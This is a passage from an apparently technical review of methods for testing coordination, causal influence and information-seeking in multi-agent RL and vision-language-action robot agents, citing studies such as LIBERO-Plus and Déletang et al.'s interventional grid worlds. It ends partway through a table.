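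To test whether memory helped, the study paired recurrent and memoryless runs that had the same seed and algorithm, and checked whether the recurrent runs earned higher returns (one-sided test, p < 0.05). It also required evidence that the recurrent policy used its memory, measured as the mutual information between the policy's history and its action, given the current observation.

An estimate from limited data can be positive even when two agents are independent, so they compared each estimate with a permutation baseline. Within each episode, they shuffled each agent's actions separately and recalculated the measure. They counted a property as present if the original value exceeded the mean of the shuffled values. They took the highest value among the agents, then the highest among the combinations of algorithm and network. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed.

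| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raised returns | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, redesigned maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, redesigned | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
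| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The audit's most solid result is that memory raised returns in 16 scenarios, because this comparison rests mainly on scores. Memory might still be useful in some of the other 21, where better-trained recurrent networks might have benefited from it. A recurrent network can in principle match a memoryless one by not using its memory, so a much lower score means it trained badly. On one original Overcooked layout, the recurrent teams typically scored 220 points less than the memoryless ones, and they also did worse on nine of the eleven redesigned layouts. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms failed to make good use of recurrent networks in Hanabi.

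Action coupling appeared in 24 scenarios and directed action information in 30. Ten scenarios, including two of the three redesigned StarCraft maps, had directed action information but no action coupling. The audit concludes that agents there influence one another over time without matching their moves at any one moment.

The Overcooked results come closest to testing the measures. In the original version, where both cooks see the whole kitchen, private information flow appeared in one of the five layouts. It appeared in nine of the eleven layouts in the redesigned version, whose designers deliberately hid information that a teammate has. Tessera and colleagues take this as validation because the measure detected what the designers intended. The redesigned StarCraft maps had a similar aim, but two thirds of both the old and the new maps passed. There were only three new maps, so that comparison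 can't establish much.

The redesign of Overcooked had more chances of passing than the original, with four combinations of algorithm and network instead of two. But the extra attempts don't account for the whole contrast. With IPPO alone, the higher of the two average values was between 0.03 and 0.08 on the original layouts and between 0.09 and 0.11 on the redesign's six new layouts. On the five layouts in both versions, it was higher in the redesign on three and the same on two. The exact value is zero in both versions, so B can't have been missing the information either. The estimates may differ because the summaries of B's history leave out more in one version than in the other.

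### Problems with the baseline and the maxima

A score above the mean of the shuffled values is weak evidence that two agents' actions depend on each other. If the agents ignored each other and the baseline were otherwise sound, their score would still exceed that mean about half the time by chance. Taking the maximum over several combinations makes this more likely. If each combination independently had a one-half chance of exceeding the mean, at least one would do so 75% of the time with two combinations and 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94% of the time with four.

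Tessera and colleagues call their procedure conservative because it declares a property absent only when no agent under any algorithm shows it. That is fair for claims of absence, but the procedure is lenient about claims of presence, which need only one such agent. They also warn against using the measures as hard pass/fail tests, yet the counts in the table come from such a test. The counts also don't show how small some effects are. All five original Overcooked layouts passed the test for action coupling with average values of 0.01 or 0.02, meaning that one agent's move removed 1 or 2% of the remaining uncertainty about the other's.

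Shuffling an agent's actions in time breaks their link to the agent's own observations as well as to its partner, and a stricter threshold would not fix this. The shuffled baseline describes an agent that reacts to nothing, but the right comparison is an agent that reacts to what it sees and ignores its partner.

Memoryless teams can serve as a reference because a memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so its exact dependence on history, given that observation, is zero. Yet on the five original Overcooked layouts, the estimates for memoryless teams ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 of the remaining uncertainty, and on four of the five they were higher than those for recurrent teams. This is probably because the estimator can't take full account of a complicated observation, and the previous few observations, which closely resemble it, supply some of the information the estimator missed.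 The shuffled baseline doesn't include this error, because after shuffling no observation predicts the actions. The audit's statement that every policy depended on history is therefore much weaker than the figure of 37 out of 37 suggests.

The audit correctly warns that its measures don't establish cause, as the delayed light shows. But its rule for directed action information contradicts that warning and overstates the result by describing a pass as "indicating genuine causal influence from past actions". The researchers could have determined whether the influence was causal by forcing one agent's moves in a simulator. They ran one experiment of this general kind, adding noise to the agents' observations in two MPE scenarios. Returns fell further in the scenario where actions had shown more dependence on observations, which is encouraging, though two scenarios aren't enough to confirm a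 measure.

### Three predators and one prey

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, dealt with a shared cause by changing what one agent did. Three predators chased one prey in a bounded two-dimensional space, and all three earned a reward whenever one touched it. The prey's maximum acceleration was 33% higher than a predator's and its top speed 25% higher, so a lone predator would rarely catch it and the team had a strong reason to learn to coordinate. The predators learned with MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent's value estimate uses every agent's state and action during training.

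To measure influence, the researchers borrowed convergent cross mapping (CCM) from ecology. It assumes that if predator A influences predator B, B's movements will contain information about A's. The researchers describe B at each moment by a list of its last few positions. To estimate where A was at a given moment, they find the other moments when B's list was most similar and average A's positions at those moments. They repeat this for many moments and check how well the estimates match A's real positions. Accurate estimates of A from B are evidence that A influences B, not that B influences A. The estimates should also become more accurate, or "converge", as the researchers use more of the recording, because a longer recording contains lists that are more alike.

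The method can wrongly suggest that predators A and B respond to each other when they are only chasing the same prey, because B's position roughly indicates the prey's, which roughly indicates A's. To rule this out, Barton and colleagues took control of one predator in the test episodes and moved it irregularly, like a double pendulum, regardless of where the prey was. If the other predators' movements still depended on this one's, a shared pursuit couldn't be the reason.

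They also hand-coded two teams as reference agents. Each Chaser accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored its teammates. Spring predators chased in the same way, but simulated springs pulled on them according to their teammates' positions and velocities, so their movements had to depend on one another.

| Team | Mean reward per episode | Standard deviation | Influence of the pendulum-driven predator |
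|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (MADDPG) | 13.70 | 2.57 | Slight |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 | Strong |
| Chaser | 1.85 | 0.66 | None detectable |

The learned team earned more than three times as much reward as the Springs and more than seven times as much as the Chasers. (The paper labels these rewards as log-scaled but describes the lead as roughly tenfold, which fits better if the figures are not log-scaled.) Yet the learned team's measured influence was close to that of the Chasers, which could not coordinate. A follow-up, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (Barton, Waytowich and Asher, 2018), calls the two "almost indistinguishable". The Springs had by far the strongest influence but earned much less than the learned team, so strong dependence doesn't guarantee high reward either.

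The experiment is small, with ten test episodes for each team, from different starting positions. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell from the spread in the table whether another learned team would behave the same way. They plot the CCM scores but give no statistical test of the gap between the learned team and the Chasers.

The experiment is good evidence that the learned predators responded little to an unusual teammate, but weaker evidence that they had not coordinated during ordinary hunts. They had only hunted with partners that pursued the prey, so they might have coordinated with those partners and still ignored the pendulum, which swung aimlessly. Or they might have learned a convention, such as each covering one part of the space, that doesn't require them to respond to each other.

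A lesser concern is that influence could arise without teamwork, if the prey fled from the pendulum-driven predator and the others followed the prey. The same could have happened with the Chasers, but they showed no detectable influence.

Later work supports the warning about scores and shows that agents' moves can depend on each other without the agents coordinating. Atif and colleagues, whose predators could each capture prey alone, compared trained pairs with randomly moving predators facing the same trained prey. On their small grid, the trained pairs were more often together at a capture in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they took positions on opposite sides of the prey less often in 21. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern. On a larger grid, many moves came from the program's rule for choosing between equally rated actions. Some predators broke ties by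 always taking the first action on the list, a move to the right. In all 12 combinations of learning method and setting, their moves depended on each other more than those of predators that broke ties at random, yet none of these pairs coordinated.

The difficulty of the chase may matter too. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained pursuers with a curriculum that made the task gradually harder. They could catch an evader twice as fast as themselves, while competing methods failed once the pursuers' speed fell below 0.8 of the evader's. His measure of coordination reached 0.375 bits per step and rose as the pursuers became slower, but it did not rise for the competing methods. Barton and colleagues' predators had 0.8 times the top speed of their prey. Their task may have been easy enough to do well without much coordination, though the two environments differ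 too much for a direct comparison, and Grupen's pursuers also shared a target.

### Choosing a measure, a time lag and a shuffle

The investigator chooses a comparison based on the claim they wrote down beforehand. Each claim needs its own comparison, with a shuffle that destroys the dependence in question and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Claim | What to compare | What to hold fixed | What to shuffle |
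|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share a habit that their current observations don't explain | Their simultaneous moves | Both current observations | B's moves, among moments with matching observations |
| B responds to A | A's past and B's next move | B's own past and any recorded common cause | A's whole record, between episodes with the same common causes |
| C responds to A and B jointly | Both pasts and C's next move | C's own past and any recorded common cause | The records of A and B together, between such episodes |

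The second row applies to two robots at a doorway. She would hold fixed B's recent movements and whether the door chime had sounded, because the chime could make both robots act. If the chime isn't recorded in the log, no measure can correct for it, and she has to intervene as Barton and colleagues did. She should not hold B's current camera image fixed, because that image is how A could affect B.

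None of these comparisons shows whether the dependence is useful. To find out, a researcher can count events that matter to the task. *Coordination Matters* (2026) proposes counting how often agents choose the same job, block each other's way, or succeed at joint actions, along with wasted moves and delays. These counts will include cases where two robots respond to each other but still jam a doorway.

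To choose a time lag, she should first work out how soon B could react. If B's camera and motors take half a second, any dependence at a shorter lag must come from something else, such as a chime or a habit, so checking shorter lags can reveal common causes. A single fixed lag can miss some reactions, because B may react after one second on some occasions and three on others. DAI uses the whole past, so she wouldn't have to choose a lag, but a long history takes far more data to estimate. As a compromise, she can try several plausible lags on half of the episodes, pick one, and test it on the other half.

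The shuffle must also preserve how long each robot keeps doing the same thing. Suppose two robots ignore each other and, at the same moment every 20 steps, each picks left or right at random and holds it until the next pick. A recording of 1,000 steps contains 50 choices per robot, so chance gives an average estimate of about 1 / (2 × 50 × ln 2) ≈ 0.014 bits. If the investigator shuffles single steps, she treats the recording as 1,000 separate choices and gets an average of about 0.0007 bits, which is 20 times too low. The estimate for these robots would exceed that baseline about four times in five. If she instead shuffles whole 20-step blocks, or pairs A's record from one episode with B's from another, the baseline is correct.

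She compares the real value with all the shuffled values, not only their mean. If 9 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. If she reports the highest value among several agents, lags or algorithms, she should also take the maximum over the same set in every shuffle, so that the baseline also reflects picking the highest of several values.

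A very long recording can make a trivial dependence statistically significant, so the investigator also needs to set a minimum size. Before measuring any trained agents, Atif and colleagues decided to count a dependence between moves only if it reached 0.05 bits, had the same direction in at least eight of ten training runs, and passed a statistical test. Before relying on her rule, the investigator should run the whole calculation on a pair like the Chasers and a pair like the Springs. If the rule counts a dependence between the Chasers, the error is in what she held fixed or how she shuffled, and she should correct it before she looks at the trained robots.

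## Changing the environment to find what drives an agent

An investigator who can run the agent, rather than only study recordings of it, can change one thing in its surroundings and see whether its behaviour changes.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a robot turns left because it sees a bridge on the left. She runs the robot until just before the turn and saves the complete state, including the robot's memory and the random seed. From that state, she runs one branch unchanged and another with only the bridge moved to the right. She repeats this with many seeds, then compares how often the robot turns left with the bridge on each side.

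The unchanged branch should reproduce the original run exactly. If it doesn't, the saved state is missing something, and that could also make the two branches differ. The experimenter needs many seeds because a single pair of runs may differ by chance. She can't save the state of a physical robot, so she resets the scene by hand and tosses a coin to decide which version to run next, so that a warming motor or fading daylight affects both versions about equally.

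The procedure works for any cause the experimenter can control, such as a partner's movements, a message, or what a camera shows when it turns.

### Floor or reward

Déletang and colleagues used a simulator that could rewind and branch runs to try this procedure in six small grid worlds. One was a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand and a reward at the end of the left or right arm. They trained one agent only in mazes where each type of floor always appeared with the reward on the same side, and another in mazes with all four combinations of floor and reward side.

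| Test | Agent trained on matched floors | Agent trained on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward left, floor matching: goes left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Reward right, floor matching: goes right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Reward set to left, whatever the floor: goes left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Reward set to right, whatever the floor: goes right | 47.3% | 99.6% |
| Floor set to grass, whatever the reward: goes to grass's side | 99.6% | 51.5% |
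| Floor set to sand, whatever the reward: goes to sand's side | 98.7% | 49.7% |

The first two rows are all that recordings would show, and there the agents look alike. Once the reward no longer depends on the floor, the agent trained on matched floors finds it only about half the time. That is what an agent following the floor would achieve, because the floor now matches the reward in half of the mazes. (The paper's description pairs grass with the right arm and its results pair it with the left, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

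Moving the reward showed that this agent wasn't following it. Déletang and colleagues had to change the floor as well to learn what the agent followed instead. They thought of the floor because it was easy to see in the maze, but they warn that what drives an agent will often be much harder to find.

The figure 99.6% recurs because each probability estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed runs. If 1,000 runs divide evenly among four combinations, each has 250, and a perfect record gives (250 + 1) / (250 + 2) ≈ 99.6%. So these agents probably never failed. Still, 250 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2%. The paper lists its lack of confidence intervals as a limitation.

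### Memory in the agent or on the wall

In another maze, a tile at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the end. The two agents could see only one tile around themselves, so they could no longer see the cue when they had to turn. Only one agent's network had an internal memory, yet both agents reached the correct end in at least 97% of undisturbed runs.

Déletang and colleagues suspected that the agent without memory walked along the wall on the correct side and later turned towards whichever wall was next to it. To test this, they pushed each agent across to the opposite wall partway down the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs, but the agent without memory did so in only 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other.

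These scores are more informative than scores near 50% would have been. If the push had only confused the agent, the agent would probably have turned the right way about half the time. Instead, it almost always turned the wrong way, as it would if it took its direction from the wall. The opposite wall was also familiar, because the agent walked along it whenever the cue pointed there.

### Where a skill stops, and a run that nobody can repeat

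An investigator can also use interventions to find the limits of a skill. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect rewards anywhere in a square room and another to collect them only in the southern quarter. Both collected more than 98% of rewards in the south. When the reward was elsewhere, the first agent did equally well, but the second collected 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. The second agent may have looked for the reward and sometimes got lost, or it may have wandered and sometimes bumped into it, and these figures don't distinguish between the two. A reference agent that ignored rewards would have shown how often wandering alone finds the reward, but the experiment didn't include one.

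Sometimes nobody can rerun the agent, for example because it belongs to another company. Déletang and colleagues considered a single recording in which an unknown agent enters one of two rooms, each with a red and a green reward, and takes the red one. They asked what it would have taken if the gate to the other room had opened instead. To answer, they trained two reference agents, one to seek red and one to seek green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Seeing it take red raised the probability that it was a red-seeker to 0.996. The probability that it would also have taken red in the other room is then

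0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992.

This confidence comes mostly from assuming there are only two types of agent. If the agent might instead be a third type that takes the nearest reward, the recording supports a much weaker prediction. Déletang and colleagues accept that such claims mean little without a suitable population of known agents.

### Finding the leader with one forced move

Two agents, blue and red, step left or right at the same time. One leads by choosing at random, and the other tries to match it but sometimes moves at random. As in the earlier copying example, we can't tell from recordings which one leads, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5.

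Déletang and colleagues then forced red to go left. If blue is the leader, it still goes left half the time. If blue is the imitator, it goes left about 89% of the time, judging by the published results. So the probability that blue leads becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.89) ≈ 0.36 if blue goes left, and

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.11) ≈ 0.82 if blue goes right.

A mismatch shifts the odds more than a match does, because an imitator rarely fails to match, while a leader matches half the time by chance. One forced move leaves plenty of doubt, but repeating the test reduces it. If blue matched nine of ten forced moves, the probability that it leads would fall to about 2.5%.

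### The door and the key

The last of the six experiments traced a chain of causes. A reward lay behind a door that was either open or closed, and a key in the room could open it. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with both open and closed doors and another only with closed ones. When the door was closed, both agents took the key 99.8% of the time. When it was open, the first agent took the key 51.3% of the time and the second 99.6%, so whether the door was open affected only the first agent's decision to take the key.

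When the researchers prevented the first agent from taking the key, it got the reward only 49.7% of the time. The key's importance isn't apparent from the agent's recordings, in which it got the reward in 97.4% of runs with the key and 98.9% of runs without it. In most of the runs without the key, the door was already open.

They then combined the two steps to estimate how much the door affects the reward by way of the key. For the first agent, the result is

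closed: 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 ≈ 0.978

open: 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 ≈ 0.744

The difference is 0.23, compared with 0.001 for the second agent. The formula uses the key's average value across open and closed doors, so it measures how strongly this chain operates and doesn't predict results. When the door was open, the agent actually got the reward 99.5% of the time, not 74.4% (the 0.744 above).

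Without the key, the second agent got the reward only 33.4% of the time. If the door was open in half of the runs, the agent must have failed at some open doors too. It had trained only with closed doors, so it may never have learned to walk through an open one without a key. Removing the key deprived the agent of something it needed, but also put it in an unfamiliar situation. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the failures, a problem that affects most tests of robots.

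### Robots that carry out the old task

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for vision-language-action models. Its test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' positions, and many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to these scenes and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates of three of them.

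| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Newer models do better on some of these changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose for a model that plans movements in a frame of reference based on what it currently sees.

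These scores show which changes hurt performance, but not why. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that leave the familiar movement correct from changes that require a new one. A robot can still succeed with its usual movement if someone rewords the instruction or repaints the bowl, but it needs a new movement if the bowl and the plate have swapped places or the instruction now asks for the plate. The table averages the paper's results over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

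| Change | Familiar movement still correct? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Yes | 96% | 92% |
| New appearance of objects | Usually | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swapped | No | 27% | 1% |
| Different task requested | No | 26% | 20% |

How the robots failed is better evidence of memorised behaviour than their scores. Chen and colleagues watched π0.5 in 381 altered runs and labelled each one. In 69% the robot followed a familiar routine, usually the original task but sometimes another one from training. In 27% it did, or nearly did, what the changed scene or instruction required, and in only 4% its movements lost all coherence. The 69% figure depends on which changes they chose, and it rose to 87% when they left out two kinds of change for which a familiar routine could still be right. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed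 in 91% of them on whether the robot had followed a familiar routine.

This kind of memorisation is subtler than replaying a recorded path. When Chen and colleagues moved the requested object by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 runs. They then put another object in its usual place and shifted that object by 10 cm. In all nine runs the robot reached for the wrong object, but it adjusted to the shift. The robot was choosing the object by its location and using its camera to guide its hand. The swap test by Zhang and colleagues, described at the start, couldn't distinguish this from replaying a path, because another object stood in the familiar place.

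Similarly, in *LIBERO-PRO*, a model told to fetch the salad dressing picked up a can of alphabet soup that had taken its place. The paper's tests with greater distances also show the limits of visual correction. OpenVLA and π0 almost always failed once the object had moved more than 0.2 in the benchmark's distance units, and π0.5 once it had moved more than about 0.4.

However, the original *LIBERO-PRO* scores for changed instructions are unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that its released code read the instruction from a file name, so the robot received the old instruction while the simulator scored the new task. Even a robot that followed instructions perfectly would have seemed unable to do new tasks and unaffected by rewording. The maintainers have acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table above come from corrected code. To check the correction, Chen and colleagues wrote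 a program that read the instruction and was given the position of every object. It completed 90 of 100 new tasks in the group where π0.5 completed 11%, so the new instructions were reaching the robot and the tasks were possible.

### Does the robot use the instruction?

Fei and colleagues blanked out the instruction and found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Vision Overrides Language*, with success rates of 98.2% without the words and 98.4% with them. But on a group in which ten tasks share the same scene, removing the words cut success from 97.9% to 10.0%, about what a robot would achieve by always doing the same task. In most other scenes the objects on the table reveal the task, so a robot can succeed without the words even if it normally uses them.

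Fang and colleagues therefore wrote new instructions that a robot could carry out in the familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of runs and the old training task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. When the researchers removed the old task's object from one set of scenes, average success on the new tasks across three models rose from 20% to 40%. So the robots could sometimes follow the new instructions, but the familiar object had drawn them away from the requested task. Part of this gain may come from having one fewer object to choose from.

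When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 switched to another task it had been trained on in 21 of 30 runs. If it had ignored the instruction, it would have kept doing the original task. The new wording therefore affected what the robot did, even though it did not do the task it was asked to do. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong for π0.5.

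### Failures that come from unfamiliar images

The failures after a camera move are mostly of a different kind. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved the camera by up to 15 cm and 60 degrees but left the robot's policy unchanged. They then used a separate network to redraw each image as it would have looked from the old position.

| Camera move | π0.5 with the new images | π0.5 with redrawn images |
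|---|---|---|
| Small | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Medium | 72.2% | 94.8% |
| Large | 45.0% | 92.5% |

The redrawing network had learned only from pictures of scenes, never from robot movements, so it can't have supplied the skill. π0.5 could already do these tasks and failed because of how the images looked. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) support this with a different method in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*. They rescaled and shifted the model's internal image features, adjusting only about 4,000 numbers, and success from new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. Their evidence is a little weaker because they tuned those numbers on one new demonstration of each task.

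Failures from a new starting pose are harder to explain. The robot may be repeating a memorised movement, which would miss if it began in the wrong place, but it may also fail because the arm looks different to the camera and its joint readings are unfamiliar. When Fei and colleagues retrained a model on more than 20,000 varied runs, its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while its success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. New starting poses therefore probably involve a different difficulty from a moved camera.

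*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested three such models on real robots and found that new colours and shapes did little harm. But models that had learned to shake a pepper pot once or three times did badly when asked to shake it twice, because they lost track of how many shakes they had made. A model that receives only the current image has no obvious way to count them. The pot and the table looked the same as in training, so unfamiliar images don't explain this failure.

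### When a change breaks an agent by being strange

Fei and colleagues also replaced every camera image with a black frame. Success fell almost to zero, which they took as confirmation that the models rely on vision. The models surely do, but this test is poor evidence for it, because a network that has never received a black frame might respond with wild movements even if it had made no use of the pictures before. When the researchers blacked out only the camera that viewed the whole scene and kept the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs, which shows that they can often do without the wider view. This result is easier to interpret because an agent that still succeeds after losing some information didn't need it for those runs, whereas an agent that fails may have needed the information or may only have been disrupted by the change.

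A strange input can badly mislead an investigator about what drives an agent. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 22 changes at three strengths, comparing each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task and seed. Adding distracting content to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.4% of its normal rate. The extra words themselves must have disrupted the model, rather than any loss of information from the instruction, because the same kind of model succeeded in 69.1% of runs with no instruction at all in tests by Fang and colleagues. An investigator who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that OpenVLA-OFT follows instructions closely.

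**Realistic substitutes.** The simplest precaution is to replace an input with one the agent could plausibly have encountered. To test whether a robot uses the sight of a bottle, it is better to show it the same table with the bottle moved than to show it a black frame. Similarly, the instructions that Fang and colleagues wrote for familiar scenes are better substitutes than a blank or a string of random letters. The investigator should also confirm that the altered task is still possible, as Chen and colleagues did with their program.

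The investigator can also make a control change, which looks just as strange to the robot but leaves the information it needs alone. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of normal runs, 85% when she moves an irrelevant bottle by 20 cm, and 30% when she moves the requested bottle the same distance. About 10 points of the 65-point loss could come from the scene looking different, leaving 55 that she can attribute to the position of the requested bottle. This assumes that the two moves are equally strange to the robot, which she can't measure directly. The control matters because a change in appearance alone can lower performance. On LIBERO's longest tasks, Chen and colleagues found that changing only the appearance of objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 91.8% to 66.8%. Swapping the objects reduced it to 9.4%, and some of that larger fall may also have come from strangeness.

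A reference agent can serve as a further control, by showing whether the changed environment is too hard for that kind of agent. Chen and colleagues trained a model to control a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and it succeeded in only 3 of 40 attempts when objects stood in new positions. The same kind of model succeeded in 30 of 40 when trained on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, and in 35 when the training method also paired matching demonstrations from different layouts. These models hadn't seen the test positions either, so the positions can't have been too strange for such a robot to handle.

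**Graded changes.** Increasing a change in small steps shows how large it must be before performance drops. In *LIBERO-MOR*, mild, medium and strong motion blur reduced π0.5 to 67.0%, 35.6% and 0.5% of its normal success, while another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% throughout. Even the mildest form of the distracting instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5%. But strong blur makes images look unfamiliar and also removes detail, so a steady decline doesn't show which of these causes the failures. A decline can also result from how the scale was made. Fei and colleagues sorted their tasks into five levels of difficulty by how often four models failed them, so success was bound to fall from one level to the next.

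Varying the size of a change is most useful when each explanation predicts a different movement. The investigator can shift a bottle by 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm and measure how far the gripper's closing point moves each time. If the robot is tracking the bottle, the closing point will move as far as the bottle did. If it is repeating a fixed path, the gripper will keep closing in the old place. If the change has only disrupted the robot's behaviour, the closing points will scatter.

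## Testing whether an agent looks in order to find out

Moving a bottle shows whether a robot acts on what its camera sees, but not whether the robot pointed its camera there to find the bottle. A camera on a robot's body turns with the body, so the robot sees more of a room just by walking through it. Another robot may turn its head at every junction out of habit and see the bridge each time, even when it already knows which way to go.

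A log of camera angles shows that the sensor moved, and the images show what came into view. To claim that the robot looked because it needed the information, an investigator has to know what the robot would have done if it already had that information.

### Acting on the world and acting to find out

David Kirsh and Paul Maglio introduced terms for this difference in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994). A pragmatic action brings the agent physically closer to its goal, while an epistemic action improves what the agent knows or makes a problem easier to solve in its head. They studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fit them together. The players turned shapes more often than they needed to, sometimes before a shape had fully appeared. Turning a shape on the screen took about a third of a second, while imagining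 it turned took about a second, so the extra turns could save time. An observer who judged turns only by whether they moved a shape towards its final position would have counted the extra ones as mistakes.

Turning a camera rarely changes anything else in the scene, so any benefit must come from the information it provides. Hand movements are harder to classify. The humanoid robot that Li and colleagues had scan a table for a croissant also had to find a cylinder under one of two upturned bowls. Lifting a bowl reveals what is underneath but also lets the robot pick up the cylinder, so a robot that knew where the cylinder was would still have to lift that bowl. Lifting the empty bowl could only be a search or a habit. It might well be a habit, because the people who operated the robot for its training examples always lifted the right-hand bowl first. An investigator could let the robot watch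 someone put the cylinder under the left bowl, then test it within five seconds, which is as far back as its memory goes. If it still lifted the right bowl first, it would probably be acting out of habit.

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter used a test of this kind in *Do Apes and Children Know What They Have Seen?* (2001). They put a reward in one of several tubes and let chimpanzees, orangutans and young children choose a tube. In some trials the participants watched the reward go in, and in others a screen blocked their view. Before choosing, the participants could bend down and look into the tubes. Both the apes and the children looked more often when they had not seen where the reward went.

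Researchers disagree about whether this means apes are aware of what they know. An ape might reach when it remembers where the food is and search when it doesn't, without thinking about its own knowledge. On either explanation, looking depends on a lack of information, and investigators usually want to test only this narrower claim in a robot. The tubes, reward and available actions stay the same throughout, and only what the participant has seen changes.

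### When a look is worth its cost

Suppose that a robot faces two bridges. One is unsafe, and the robot has no idea which. Crossing safely is worth 1, failing to cross is worth 0, and looking costs 0.1. If the robot chooses without looking, its expected result is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

If it looks, it always finds the safe bridge, so its expected result is

1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Looking therefore gives the robot a net gain of 0.4. If somebody has already told the robot which bridge is safe, it gets 1 without looking and 0.9 with looking, so it should not look.

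The same calculation covers cases in between, where the robot has a hint that is right with probability p, and p is at least 0.5. Following the hint gives p and looking gives 0.9, so looking is better only when p is below 0.9. The value of looking also depends on what the robot can do with the answer. If a fence blocks one bridge and the other is unsafe half the time, the robot can find out by looking whether the open bridge is safe. But it gets 0 whether it stays put or falls, so looking leaves it 0.1 worse off.

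| Situation | Expected result without looking | Expected result with looking | Should the robot look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Hint that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Hint that is right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.9 | No |
| Told the answer | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| No hint, and looking costs 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| No hint, and only one bridge open | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |

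A trained robot is unlikely to change its behaviour at exactly 0.9, but it should look less as the hints improve. A robot that turns its head at every junction will look equally often in all six situations. A robot rewarded for seeing new things would also look when only one bridge was open, because the view would still be new.

The robot must have had a chance to learn what a hint means. If it never received hints in training, it may ignore a perfect one because it doesn't understand it, and look anyway. The investigator will then wrongly conclude that it looks out of habit.

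### A walking robot that learned to control its camera

*LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross dangerous ground and reach a goal whose position it was not told. The robot had one depth camera, which measures distances, on a mount it could pan and tilt. One type of terrain, like the example above, had two bridges between two platforms. One bridge had a pit that the robot couldn't see until it came near.

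The reward did not depend directly on the camera. The robot gained reward for shortening its remaining route to the goal and for arriving, and lost reward for falling and for taking time. If it walked somewhere to check and then walked back, the gains and losses for progress cancelled out, leaving only the time penalty. Pointing the camera somewhere useful could therefore increase the reward only by helping the robot reach the goal.

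A fixed calculation converted the images into two maps of the ground around the robot, one detailed and one coarse, and the robot's network received these maps instead of the images. The maps also served as the robot's memory. Evidence in them faded, with a half-life of about one second in the detailed map and about seven seconds in the coarse one, so the robot had to look at dangerous places again when it reached them.

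Gökbakan and colleagues compared four versions of the robot. One had a camera fixed level and facing forwards. Another swept its camera from side to side every 12 seconds and up and down every 7.4 seconds, whatever the robot was doing. A third learned to control its camera. The fourth could also control its camera, and it received complete maps of the terrain with the goal marked. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it four times per seed on 100 unseen layouts of each terrain. Each figure below, except the averages, therefore covers 2,000 episodes.

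| Terrain | Fixed camera | Scripted sweeps | Learned gaze | Complete maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
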